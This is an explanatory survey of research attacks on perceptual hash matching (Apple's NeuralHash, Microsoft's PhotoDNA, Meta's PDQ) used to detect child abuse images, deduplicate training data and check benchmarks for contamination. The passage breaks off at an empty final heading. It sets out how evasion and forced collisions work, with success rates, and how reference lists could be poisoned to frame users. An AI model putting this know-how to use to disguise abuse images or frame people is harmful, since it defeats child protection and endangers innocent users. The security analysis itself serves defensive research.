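# Attacks on perceptual hashing and learned similarity in content moderation, training data and benchmark checks

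## How similarity matching works and how it can be fooled

Similarity matching finds copies by reducing each item, such as a photograph, video or passage of text, to a short code or list of numbers. Two items count as copies if their codes or lists are close enough. Online platforms use this method to check uploads against lists of known child sexual abuse images. AI developers use it to remove duplicates from training data, and people who test the models use it to look for exam questions that have leaked into that data. Many of the copies they need to find are inexact, and some people have a reason to disguise a copy or make an innocent item match.

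### From exact copies to near copies

Suppose a user uploads a photograph that a platform already knows and wants to block, but a messaging app has shrunk the picture and saved it again at lower quality. It looks like the same photograph to people, but the bytes of the file are quite different. The usual tool for recognising files is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any file into a short, random-looking identifier. It fails here because it is designed so that even the smallest change in the input gives a completely different output. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a guide by the UK's communications regulator, calls this the "avalanche effect". Two files with the same identifier are, for practical purposes, identical, but different identifiers don't show how much the files differ.

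A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image so that images that look alike get the same or similar codes. Ofcom gives a small example in which a program turns a photograph grey, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid. The program averages the brightness within each square, then writes a 1 or a 0 depending on whether the square is brighter or darker than the average of all 25. The resulting code is 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. Saving the photograph again at lower quality slightly alters thousands of pixels, but it seldom changes whether a square is brighter or darker than the overall average, so most of the digits stay the same.

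Perceptual hash functions in real use all standardise the image to a fixed size and range of pixel values, extract features from it, turn the features into a code, and compare that code with others. *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning* (Twenning, Baier and Göbel, 2023) compared two prominent functions and found that they differ mainly in how they extract features. Meta's PDQ uses a fixed mathematical formula, while Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network. Like PDQ, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, relies on ordinary image processing.

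Comparing two codes measures how similar two pictures look overall, not whether they show the same thing. According to Ofcom, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. Matching therefore finds only known images and close variants of them. The system compares the codes of new items with a reference list, which stores the codes of known ones. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) points out that a platform can search for abuse images this way without possessing any, which matters because possession is a crime in many countries. Organisations that can legally hold the images, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, keep them and supply the codes.

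### Measuring closeness

The simplest measure of closeness between two codes is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. If a listed image has the code 10110010 and an upload has the code 10100011, the codes differ in the fourth and eighth positions, so their Hamming distance is 2. Dividing this by the code length gives the normalised distance, here 2/8, or 0.25.

Whether that counts as a match depends on the matching threshold, the largest distance at which a system declares two items a match. A threshold of 1 lets the upload pass, which is a mistake if it is a recompressed copy. A threshold of 3 flags it, which is a false match if it is somebody's holiday photograph. Of the 256 possible 8-bit codes, 9 lie within distance 1 of the listed code and 93 lie within distance 3, so an unrelated image with a random code would match about 3.5% of the time with a threshold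 of 1 and 36% of the time with a threshold of 3.

An embedding applies the same idea without the short code. It is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an item, placed so that similar items lie close together. One can picture each list as an arrow and compare two arrows by the angle between them. The cosine similarity of lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of that angle:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

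The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the arrows. For *a* = (3, 4) and *b* = (4, 3), this gives 24/25, or 0.96, so the arrows point in almost the same direction. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it gives 0, so the arrows are at a right angle. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Subtracting the similarity from 1 turns it into a distance.

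NeuralHash combines the two approaches. Its network computes an embedding, and a further step reduces this to 96 bits. Each bit records which side of a dividing plane the embedding's arrow falls on. If the planes are placed at random, the expected share of bits that differ between two images equals the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. Arrows with a cosine similarity of 0.96 are about 16 degrees apart and differ in about 9% of their bits on average, while arrows at right angles differ in half. Copy-detection models, neural networks trained to give an image and its edited copies similar embeddings, compare the embeddings directly.

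### What counts as a match, and three ways to go wrong

Write *h*(*x*) for the code or embedding of an item *x*, *r* for an item on the reference list, *d* for the distance and τ for the threshold. The system declares a match when

*d*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*r*)) ≤ τ

and it flags *x* if this holds for any *r* on the list. Three failures follow from the definition:

- **Evasion.** Somebody alters a copy of *r* so that the distance rises above τ, though people still see the same content.
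- **Forced collision.** Somebody alters an unrelated item so that its distance to *r* falls to τ or below, though people still see the unrelated item.
- **Accidental collision.** An unrelated item lies within τ of *r* although nobody altered it for the purpose.

A system can also miss a copy that nobody tried to hide, because ordinary resizing or recompression moved its code too far from the original's. How often this happens depends on where the operator sets the threshold τ.

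McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, measured hash distances on a million Flickr photographs. The hashes of two unrelated images should differ in about half their bits, which gives a normalised distance of about 0.5. For a code of *n* independent bits, the standard deviation around that value is 1/(2√*n*), or 0.031 for the 256 bits of PDQ. Across roughly 50 million random pairs, they found a mean of 0.500 and a standard deviation of 0.032, close to the expected values. They also compared 250,000 photographs with strongly recompressed copies. The average distance was about 0.009 for PDQ, or two to three bits out of 256, and about 0.008 for NeuralHash.

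Even so, only 23% of the recompressed copies kept exactly the same PDQ code, and 49% kept the same NeuralHash code. A system that required identical codes would miss more than half of these copies, so it has to allow some difference. The average distances were far apart, at 0.01 for copies and 0.5 for unrelated photographs, but the ranges overlapped. The worst recompressed copy lay 0.445 from its original under PDQ, while the closest pair of supposedly unrelated photographs lay only 0.039 apart. Some of those pairs may really have been near-duplicates, since the researchers had removed only identical files. McKeown (2025) explains in *Beyond Hamming Distance* that when the two ranges overlap, every threshold trades missed copies against false matches.

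Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, measured that trade-off for PhotoDNA. They ran it on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, among which they had identified at least 4,629 that duplicated or closely resembled another. Microsoft does not disclose its threshold, so they tried two values that earlier researchers had recommended. With a threshold of 150, measured as the straight-line distance between codes, the function missed about 24% of the copies and produced one false match. At 175 it found 294 more copies, missing about 18%, but produced 32 false matches.

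Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake does and how many comparisons the system makes. In *PHASER* (2024), a framework for testing perceptual hashes, McKeown and colleagues cite an earlier judgement that investigators who search seized computers could perhaps tolerate missing 1% of copies, but that falsely matching 1% of unrelated images would overwhelm them. A large platform needs a far lower rate of false matches. Checking a million uploads a day against a list of a million codes takes a trillion comparisons, so an error in one comparison per billion would produce a thousand false matches daily.

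### Why an attacker can steer the result

A similarity function has to recognise a photograph after it has been recompressed, so small changes to an image must produce only small changes in the numbers the function computes. An attacker can use those numbers to tell whether a change has moved the image towards a listed item or away from it, and so guide an optimisation, a search that improves its result step by step. A cryptographic hash does not allow this, because any change to the file produces an unrelated value and the attacker cannot tell whether the change helped.

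Neural networks make the attacker's search easier. Engineers train them by calculating gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each number feeding into it changed slightly, and the same calculation works for an image's pixels. An image has hundreds of thousands of adjustable values, so changes that are individually too faint to see can add up to a large change in the output. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its classification of attacks on machine learning, notes that gradient methods apply directly to images because pixel values vary continuously. Text is harder to attack this way because words are discrete and the altered passage must keep its meaning. Hand-built image functions often include rounding steps that leave no usable gradient. This slows attackers down, but one who can run the function enough times can estimate the missing information from its outputs.

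Forcing a collision is harder than evading a match. In the 8-bit example with a threshold of 1, an evader succeeds with any of the 247 codes outside the matching zone, whereas a forced collision has to land on one of the 9 inside it. According to Twenning and colleagues, an evader must have the image and be able to compute its hash. An attacker forcing a collision needs at least one hash from the reference list, and the organisations that hold those lists guard them.

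Developers can train a function to resist such steering, but NIST describes an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Many published defences have also failed once researchers designed attacks specifically against them.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the inner workings of the matching function, while a black-box attacker can only observe its outputs. NIST regards white-box access as a strong assumption, made mainly to test a system against the worst possible attacker. It considers black-box attacks more practical because they need only a service's ordinary interface, and reports that recent ones typically take fewer than a thousand queries against neural networks that classify images. An attacker may also build a substitute model and alter an image to fool it, and the same image may then fool the real target.

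Attackers described as "black-box" can have very different levels of access, though. Microsoft has never published the steps of PhotoDNA, so Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel could not inspect them, but they had leaked code that computes its hashes and could run it unobserved on as many images as they liked. A user who sees only that a post has disappeared learns far less from each attempt and risks losing the account.

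Operators therefore have a reason to keep their functions secret. Ofcom agrees that secrecy reduces the opportunities for attack, but says that outside scrutiny could help reduce accidental errors and make the public more willing to accept the system. Abelson and colleagues support openness, citing an old principle of security engineering that a designer should assume the enemy already knows the system.

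It is less clear how well laboratory attacks work against deployed platforms, and Ofcom wrote in 2022 that evidence on this was lacking. One of the few field studies examined a related system, a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work NIST summarises, examined 4,600 samples that the detector had been uncertain about and identified 100 that attackers had disguised. The attackers had made simple edits without using optimisation, so testing only sophisticated attacks could miss the more common threat.

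### Matching on a server or on the user's device

Platforms have traditionally done their matching on their own servers. The operator chooses a hash function, a child-protection organisation supplies the reference list, and the server checks whatever users send. Reviewers may look at suspected matches before the company reports them. End-to-end encryption prevents server-side matching because the server cannot read the data it handles. The proposed solution is client-side scanning, in which software on the user's device checks the content before encryption or upload.

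Supporters argue that scanning on users' devices preserves encrypted communication while still allowing the authorities to detect serious crimes. Abelson and colleagues reply that it amounts to mass surveillance, because it searches private devices without a warrant or any suspicion of the individual, and only a policy decision limits what it looks for. That dispute would remain even if the matching were perfect. Moving the matching to the device also makes it easier to attack. At least part of the algorithm has to run on hardware that the attacker owns, and a skilled person can extract and study it, which turns a black-box problem into a white-box one. Cryptography may keep the reference list unreadable, but the device still has to compute the hash. A server can also compare activity across many accounts, which a single phone cannot do. Ofcom judges that operators can often detect and respond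 to attacks on server-side systems, but that this may be considerably harder on users' devices.

### What errors cost in three uses

In content moderation, a missed copy means that an abuse image keeps circulating, while a false match can lead to an innocent person losing an account or facing a police inquiry. According to Twenning and colleagues, an attacker can also use forced collisions to frame someone by sending them harmless-looking images, or release so many such images that reviewers cannot keep up. Human review offers some protection against false matches but none against evasion, because nobody reviews an image that the system never flagged. The balance between missed copies and false matches matters more as hash matching spreads. Ofcom recommends it for certain services in its *Statement* (2026) on intimate images shared without consent. Under Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate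 proportion of human review for intimate image abuse*, providers deciding how much to review should consider whether they have set their matching to prioritise recall, the share of true copies that it finds.

In training data, a missed duplicate makes a model train on the same item repeatedly, and a missed abuse image stays in a collection that other developers may download and reuse. A false match removes an item that had no duplicate. Losing one item among billions hardly matters, but a threshold that repeatedly matches distinct items because they look similar can reduce the number of examples of a whole subject or style.

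Benchmark checks look for contamination, meaning test questions or close variants of them in a model's training data. If a check misses a leaked question, the model may answer it from memory and get a score that overstates its ability. If a check wrongly matches a question to unrelated training text, the evaluators may discard a sound question or discount a result the model reached without having seen the answer.

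## Apple's NeuralHash

In early August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs against a list of known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud Photos. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe this as the first prominent attempt to move such matching from a company's servers to its users' devices. Apple dropped the plan before launching it, but NeuralHash, the hash function it relied on, was already on users' devices, and outsiders soon found it and began testing it.

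### How the system would have worked

The neural network in NeuralHash has 1.8 million parameters. It computes an embedding of 128 numbers for each photograph, which NeuralHash then reduces to a 96-bit code. Apple (2021) stresses in its *Security Threat Model Review* that the network was not trained on abuse images. NeuralHash only looks for copies of listed photographs, so a parent's own picture of a child in the bath should not match any of them.

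Apple published the review on 13 August, about a week after the announcement. Critics feared that governments would turn the system for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) into a tool of mass surveillance, as MacRumors reported in *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). The review describes a comparison split between the phone and Apple's servers, so that neither could read the results alone.

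Each phone would hold an encrypted copy of the reference list. When the phone uploaded a photograph, it would compute the hash, compare it with the encrypted list and attach the result to the photograph as a "safety voucher". The phone could not read the result, and Apple could not read it until the account passed a set number of matches, initially 30. Phones would also mix in dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count the matches below that number. Above it, Apple could open only the matching vouchers, each of which would contain a small version of the photograph, such as a low-resolution copy.

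A second perceptual hash, run only on Apple's servers, would then compare the small versions with the list again. Apple's reviewers would look at any that still matched. If they saw abuse images, they would disable the account and report it to a child-protection organisation (in the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children).

Apple could not legally hold the original images, so it could not check the list of hashes itself. It planned to use only hashes that at least two child-protection organisations, working under different governments, had submitted independently. Every iPhone worldwide would get the same list as part of the operating system, and users would be able to compare a fingerprint of their copy with one that Apple published.

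### The claim of one in a trillion

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account at "less than one in one trillion per year" in a public question-and-answer document that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote. The threat review explains this figure but omits "per year". Apple compared 100 million ordinary photographs with the American centre's hashes and found three false matches, or about one in 33 million. It found none among roughly 500,000 pornographic images of adults. To be cautious, it then assumed a rate of one in a million. The review calls this a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, but the two rates differ by a factor of about 33.

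A short calculation shows why a threshold of 30 looks so safe. Suppose a library holds *N* photographs, and each has a probability *p* of a false match, independently of the others. The expected number of false matches is λ = *Np*, and the probability of 30 or more is approximately

P = Σ (*k* ≥ 30) e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

If *p* is one in a million and a library has a million photographs, λ is 1 and P is about 10⁻³³. P doesn't reach one in a trillion until the library has nearly six million photographs. Apple's number is therefore easy to meet, provided that false matches are independent.

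That assumption may not hold, because people take bursts of nearly identical shots, so one false match may bring several more. The error rate may also depend on the subject of the photograph. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later found unaltered photographs of different people's faces with identical NeuralHash codes. The calculation also leaves out people who create matches on purpose. Apple relied on the second hash and the reviewers to defend against them.

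### Outsiders extract the model

On 18 August 2021, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar announced a working reconstruction of NeuralHash, based on code hidden in an existing version of iOS. Another user soon forced a collision, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Apple replied that the reconstructed version was not the one it would use to detect abuse images.

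*What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on the security blog Educated Guesswork, credits the collision to Cory Cornelius and concludes that it means "not much". Security specialists already expected that anyone with the hash function could make two dissimilar images share a hash. The post argues that the only real surprise was that a version of NeuralHash was already on people's devices.

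Apple never released the detection system, so nobody outside the company could test its reply. Struppek and colleagues think an updated network would very likely have the same weaknesses, since attackers can compute or estimate gradients for any network that runs on their own phones. Limited later evidence supports this view. A new version of NeuralHash seems to have arrived on Mac computers in early 2024, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured rates of accidental collision very similar to those of the earlier version. They did not try to force collisions in the new one.

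### What attackers achieved in the laboratory

Struppek and colleagues took their copy of the network from a Mac and compared its output with that of a separately extracted copy on 100,000 images. The two differed in one bit of one hash. The experiments therefore tested essentially the same function Apple had shipped, but not the vouchers, the second hash or the reviewers.

To test forced collisions, Struppek and colleagues built a stand-in reference list from 20,580 photographs of dogs. They altered 10,000 unrelated photographs, trying to give each one the same 96-bit code as a photograph on the list. They succeeded with 90.8% of them, after an average of about 1,200 rounds of adjustment. The altered images scored an average of 0.965 for structural similarity to their originals, where identical images score 1. Most had patches of false colour, which were sometimes obvious but often hard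 to notice. The attackers in this test could read every code on the list and pick a convenient target, which would be much harder with Apple's encrypted list.

Evasion was easier. The researchers changed at least one bit in the codes of all 10,000 test photographs, in about five rounds on average, and the similarity score stayed at 0.9999. When they limited themselves to altering a few pixels, they succeeded with 98% of the photographs and changed 21.5 pixels on average, or 0.017% of the image.

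Whether changing one bit avoids a match depends on how strictly Apple would have compared the codes. According to Educated Guesswork, the system needed identical codes, so one bit would be enough. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read Apple's documents as allowing near matches too. To account for near matches, Struppek and colleagues also tested larger changes, up to more than half of the bits. Their attack still succeeded every time, and the altered images had an average similarity of 0.96 to the originals. Unrelated images also differ in about half of their bits, so no usable threshold would have caught copies with that many changed bits.

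Those attackers had access to the network's internals. Struppek and colleagues also tested nearly 1.3 million photographs with edits that anyone could make in an ordinary image editor. Moderate compression changed only about 2% of the hash's bits, as it should with a perceptual hash. Some other simple edits changed more than a third of the bits, and a user can later undo some of these without losing any of the image.

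Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, looked for the reason behind such weaknesses. A function is linear if a change in its input produces a proportional change in its output. NeuralHash should not be linear, because any two photographs that look different should have unrelated codes, and codes should match only when the images look the same. But Bhatia and Meng found, across a large sample, that images partway between two photographs had codes roughly partway between the photographs' codes.

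This regularity lets an attacker predict what a change will do without seeing inside the network. The two researchers changed the codes of all 10,000 images they tried. The altered images had an average similarity of 0.981 to the originals, though a few were visibly damaged. The researchers never found an exact collision, but their best images matched about four-fifths of the target code's bits, compared with the half expected by chance. On this evidence, an attacker who can only run NeuralHash can evade it easily but has trouble forcing a collision, whereas one who can inspect the network can do both.

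The codes also reveal some information about the photographs. Struppek and colleagues trained a program to guess which of 85 categories a photograph belonged to from its code alone. It was right 8.8% of the time, against 1.2% for random guessing. Apple designed its protocol to hide everything about non-matching photographs from its servers, so this leak would matter mainly if somebody obtained the codes another way.

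Bhatia and Meng propose repairing NeuralHash by passing its finished code through SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash. Identical codes still give identical outputs, but codes that differ in even one bit give unrelated ones. In their tests, this made near-collisions much harder to find, and guesses of an image's category from its hash became no better than chance.

Bhatia and Meng acknowledge that the repair does nothing against evasion. It also doesn't remove exact collisions, because two images that share a code before the cryptographic step still share one after it, as Educated Guesswork points out about a similar construction. The repair also rules out near matches, so a system using it would miss about half of all strongly recompressed copies, going by McKeown and Buchanan's measurements.

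### Could somebody frame an innocent user?

Struppek and colleagues, like Twenning and colleagues, warn that attackers could use forced collisions to frame innocent people. Their experiment shows that making colliding images is easy for someone who has the hashes, but getting a person reported to the police would take much more.

The attacker first needs a listed hash. The list on the phone is encrypted, and the phone never reveals whether a photograph matched, so the attacker cannot read hashes from the device or test guesses on it. But anyone with a listed image can compute its hash using the extracted model, and Educated Guesswork expects at least some hashes to leak this way. Having the image would usually be illegal, and the attacker could not be sure that Apple's list included it, since Apple would discard any hash that came from only one jurisdiction. These obstacles would stop most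 pranksters, but probably not someone who already collects such material.

The attacker must then get about 30 altered images into the victim's photo library. Making them is the easier part, since at a success rate of 90.8%, 30 images take about 33 attempts. But the system would check only photographs being uploaded to iCloud Photos. The victim must have that service switched on and choose to save the pictures, so they have to look harmless and worth keeping. Persuading one particular person to save 30 of them would be difficult. Struppek and colleagues describe a more plausible version, in which a government spreads altered political images on social media and waits to see which of its opponents collect them.

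The images must then match on the second hash, which the attacker cannot examine. Apple says it included this hash to reject images altered to fool NeuralHash. How well it would work depends on whether the two hashes make different mistakes. Educated Guesswork calls it a good idea but doubts that outsiders can judge it, and suggests that Apple publish figures on how often both hashes are wrong about the same images. Apple could replace a compromised second hash without changing the software on anyone's phone.

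9to5Mac published a test of the first colliding pair on CLIP, an OpenAI network that relates images to text, and CLIP was not fooled. This is encouraging for Apple, but it is limited evidence because the test used a single pair of images that nobody had designed to fool CLIP.

Struppek and colleagues accept that a hidden second hash would make collision attacks less effective, but they object that the company would need to be able to decrypt users' images, which undermines the promise of privacy. Apple's design partly addresses this objection, because Apple could decrypt only small versions of matching photographs, and only once an account had passed the threshold.

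Finally, a person looks at the pictures. A reviewer who sees a protest march or a dog would not file a report, and Apple says its staff would pass the case to its engineers. Educated Guesswork says this would probably prevent most false reports to the police, but would work badly if reviewers had huge numbers of images to check. A security researcher quoted by 9to5Mac considered flooding reviewers with images the only real risk, but those images would first have to get past the second hash.

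An ordinary attacker would therefore be unlikely to get an innocent person reported this way. The victim could still lose some privacy, since strangers might look at small copies of some of their photographs. But Struppek and colleagues overstate their result when they suggest that a working collision is enough to frame someone, because they tested only the first of several barriers.

A government with influence over the list is a more serious threat, and it would not need forced collisions. If it got a political image onto the list, both hashes would correctly match that image, and only the two-jurisdiction rule and the human reviewers would guard against this misuse. Apple replied that outside auditors could check the list, that its reviewers would report only child abuse images, and that it would refuse any request to add other material.

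In *Bugs in our Pockets*, as summarised by Struppek and colleagues, Abelson and colleagues argue that there would be enormous pressure to widen the search over time, however narrow its original purpose. Apple's safeguards are strongest against secret tampering by a single government. They offer less protection against a law that openly orders Apple to look for something else, because that protection depends on whether the company can refuse.

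### Evasion bypasses the safeguards

A disguised copy that NeuralHash misses never reaches the second hash or the reviewers. The threshold would also let a person with fewer than 30 listed images escape notice without disguising any. Apple accepted missing more offenders in exchange for making fewer false accusations.

Apple's threat review does not discuss deliberate evasion. Educated Guesswork describes secrecy as the main possible countermeasure to evasion. But Apple had promised that independent researchers could inspect the software, and outsiders had already extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple devices.

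The blog also argues that Apple did not design the system to catch determined evaders, since anyone worried about detection could turn off iCloud Photos. On this view, the system would have caught people who took no precautions. There may be many such people, since the American centre received more than 21 million reports of online child exploitation in 2020, according to Struppek and colleagues. The argument is weaker for later proposals. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that the UK and the European Union have considered client-side scanning for encrypted messages. If users could not opt out, offenders would have a much stronger reason to learn how to disguise images.

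Struppek and colleagues expect that training the network on altered images would make evasion harder, but doubt it could ever make the network fully secure. Two later defences, CertPHash and DualShield, are meant to reduce the remaining vulnerability.

### Withdrawal and lawsuits

By 4 September 2021, about a month after the announcement, Apple had postponed the launch, according to a note in *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*. It abandoned the plan the following year. Apple later said in court filings that it had done so to avoid risks to users' security and privacy, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责，328亿美元CSAM集体诉讼被驳回* (2026).

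Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash remains on all Apple devices and that Apple has not disclosed what it now uses it for. When they sent Apple their findings about accidental collisions, the company reproduced all of them, acknowledged the problems and said it was looking for solutions.

The withdrawal also led to lawsuits from people who wanted Apple to scan. In 2024 two women, using the names Amy and Jessica, sued over images of their childhood abuse that they said people had stored and shared on iCloud for years. They argued that Apple knew this was happening, announced NeuralHash as a remedy and then dropped it. According to IT之家, they sought to represent about 2,680 victims and claimed up to $32.8 billion in damages.

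Judge Noël Wise dismissed the first version of the complaint but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. In July 2026 she dismissed the case for good. She relied on Section 230, the US law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post (BNN Bloomberg, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*, 2026). She found that no existing law requires companies to search for abuse images, and said that fixing the problem was up to lawmakers. She also wrote that the victims "deserve better" (Law360, *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures*). The plaintiffs' lawyers said they were considering an appeal. Because the ruling rested on Section 230, it did not decide whether NeuralHash was accurate enough to use, or whether Apple's security concerns justified dropping it.

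In a second, ongoing case, West Virginia sued Apple in February 2026, claiming that Apple's business practices and design decisions shield abuse images from detection. In July a federal court sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*).

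## Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ

Platforms use PhotoDNA and PDQ to look for abuse images, whereas Apple never used NeuralHash for this. *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) describes PhotoDNA and PDQ as the two most widely deployed perceptual hash functions, and companies scan billions of images a year with them. Engineers designed both by hand, without a neural network, so attacks on them help show whether NeuralHash's weaknesses came from its network or affect perceptual hashing in general. Researchers have evaded both functions and forced false matches on both, so the network was not the only problem.

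### The two functions and their users

Microsoft and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009. Microsoft later donated the rights to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. PhotoDNA reduces an image to 144 numbers between 0 and 255, and two images match if their numbers are close enough overall. Microsoft has published only a partial description of how it works, and companies must sign a confidentiality agreement to get the software.

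PhotoDNA's users include Google, Instagram, TikTok, Facebook and Microsoft, according to a research announcement that Muffett quotes in *PseudoDNA*. The European Commission counted more than 150 organisations using it in a 2023 report that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote. Police forces also use it, and some forensic software includes it, according to *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*.

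Facebook, now Meta, released PDQ in 2019 and published its code and a full specification. PDQ converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform, a formula that separates broad patterns of light and dark from fine detail. It keeps 256 measurements of the broad patterns and writes a 1 for each measurement above the median and a 0 for the rest.

Facebook uses PDQ, and so does the American centre in Take It Down, a service for people who want to stop the spread of sexual images taken of them before they turned 18. The user's device computes the hash and sends only the hash. The service received more than 48,000 reports in 2023, according to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024).

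PDQ's designers at Facebook explicitly warn in its specification that it is not secure against deliberate attack, as Prokos and colleagues point out. Specialists had generally accepted this weakness when a company did the matching on its own servers, because the company controlled the system and could check the results.

### Hiding listed images from PDQ

In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) tested whether an attacker could alter listed images to avoid detection by PDQ and four other hand-designed hash functions. The attacker knew the matching threshold and could compute as many hashes as needed, but did not know how the function worked. A real attacker could know more about PDQ, since anyone can download its code.

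The researchers drew 1,000 photographs at random from ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million, and repeated the experiment ten times. They made 10,000 attempts against each function, and only one attempt in total failed, against a simple function called aHash. Every attempt against PDQ succeeded at all three thresholds they tried. People could still see the same content in the altered photographs, although the changes needed to defeat PDQ seemed more visible than those needed for the other functions.

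An operator could respond by loosening the threshold so that disguised copies still match. Jain and colleagues estimated how many images this would wrongly flag on WhatsApp, whose users shared about 4.5 billion images a day in 2017, with a reference list of 100,000 images. If PDQ codes could differ in up to 70 of their 256 bits, the system would wrongly flag about a million images a day. At 85 bits it would flag about 130 million, and at 90 bits about 1.6 billion, more than a third of all images sent.

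Even the loosest threshold, which would produce a billion wrong flags a day, did not stop the attack. The attacker only had to change each image more. Longer lists also produce more wrong flags. With 500,000 listed images, even the 70-bit threshold would produce about five million a day. These estimates assume that ImageNet resembles the images people send on WhatsApp, which nobody outside the company can check.

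With the longer list and the loosest threshold, the system would catch about three-quarters of the disguised copies, but only because they matched other listed images by chance. It would also flag a large share of innocent photographs, so the operator could learn very little from a match.

Jain and colleagues considered two other remedies. An operator could add disguised copies to the reference list, but when the researchers disguised each of 100 photographs 50 times, the copies' codes were widely scattered, so listing one disguised copy would do little to catch another. An operator could also wait for several matches before acting against an account, as Apple planned to do. In the researchers' simple model, offenders whose 1,000 images included 100 disguised illegal ones were about as likely as innocent users to reach any given number of matches.

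### Forcing false matches

Prokos and colleagues studied forced collisions and included PhotoDNA, which Jain and colleagues had not tested. They ran the official PDQ code and a leaked copy of PhotoDNA extracted from forensic software. They used only the functions' outputs and needed the hash of a target image, but not the image.

The attack on PDQ succeeded for all 30 randomly chosen pairs of photographs in about three hours. The attack on PhotoDNA took about four hours per pair on a computer with a gaming graphics card. The paper gives inconsistent success rates for PhotoDNA. Its text reports success for 17 of the 30 pairs, while its tables give rates of 83% to 90% for different versions of the attack.

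These rates depend on the thresholds, which the researchers had to choose themselves. They compared 157 photographs with one another and set each threshold just below the smallest distance they found. For PDQ this gave 90 bits, the same threshold at which Jain and colleagues expected 1.6 billion wrong flags a day. No large platform could use that threshold, but 157 photographs are far too few to expose the problem. With more time, Prokos and colleagues matched the target's PDQ code exactly, but the altered photographs became very noisy.

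The evidence against PhotoDNA is stronger in this respect. The threshold was a total difference of 1,800 across the 144 numbers of its hash, and the closest forced match differed by only 342, with the picture slightly damaged. Prokos and colleagues concluded that PDQ resists forced collisions somewhat better than PhotoDNA, even though their attacks succeeded more often against PDQ.

They also disguised a photograph of a boat from PhotoDNA in under an hour, assuming an attacker who learns only whether an image matches, but gave no success rate for this attack. In *Atkscopes*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) later tested 50 pairs of images and forced matches on both functions every time. This took from a few minutes to half an hour on an ordinary processor, and they acknowledged a trade-off with image quality.

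An attacker who can force a match could send altered pictures to a victim. Prokos and colleagues also describe an attack on the reference list itself. The attacker alters an illegal image to match a harmless one, such as a political picture, and gets the altered image added to the list. The people who maintain the list would have good reason to add it, because it is a genuine abuse image. From then on, anyone who shares the untouched political picture triggers a match.

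A reviewer at the platform would still see a political picture and could dismiss the match. Prokos and colleagues accept that such review limits the harm when a company matches images on its own servers, where it can see them anyway, but they object that in an encrypted service the review itself breaks the promise of privacy. Insiders may also abuse their access. In 2019, US prosecutors charged former Twitter employees with spying on critics of the Saudi government. This objection is harder to answer than the worry about framing because it applies even if nobody is falsely reported to the police.

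### PhotoDNA's design becomes public

In March 2026, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, which gives the first mathematical description of a function they call "Alleged PhotoDNA". They use "alleged" because Microsoft has not published the original design, but their function gave the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large collection of test images.

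Knowing the design made the attacks much faster. Deryck and colleagues tested a large and varied set of images and succeeded in all or nearly all cases, within seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. They produced exact and near collisions, and disguised images without visibly changing them. The attacks worked on both PhotoDNA and their reconstruction of it.

These results also weaken a supposed advantage of hand-designed functions. Deryck and colleagues found that PhotoDNA, like NeuralHash, has gradients that an attacker can calculate directly. Prokos and colleagues had believed that it did not, and had treated this as a major obstacle. They had been held back partly by not knowing PhotoDNA's design.

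Deryck and colleagues conclude that PhotoDNA is "unreliable for the detection of illicit content" and that it is easy to incriminate someone with false matches. The evidence for evasion supports the first claim when offenders disguise their images. It does not show that PhotoDNA fails on undisguised copies, and none of these experiments measured how many offenders try to disguise theirs. The second claim goes too far because, as with NeuralHash, a forced match would still have to get past human reviewers.

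Researchers had been working with leaked software, but Microsoft reportedly confirmed that at least some of their attacks affect the version of PhotoDNA now in use. Apple, by contrast, had replied that researchers tested the wrong version. The report about Microsoft came from CyberInsider, a security news site, which did not quote the company or identify the attacks, and said that details had been withheld for safety reasons. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who studied accidental collisions separately, also say that their PhotoDNA results hold for the deployed version, and describe their discussions with Microsoft as constructive.

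### Why another study found the functions robust

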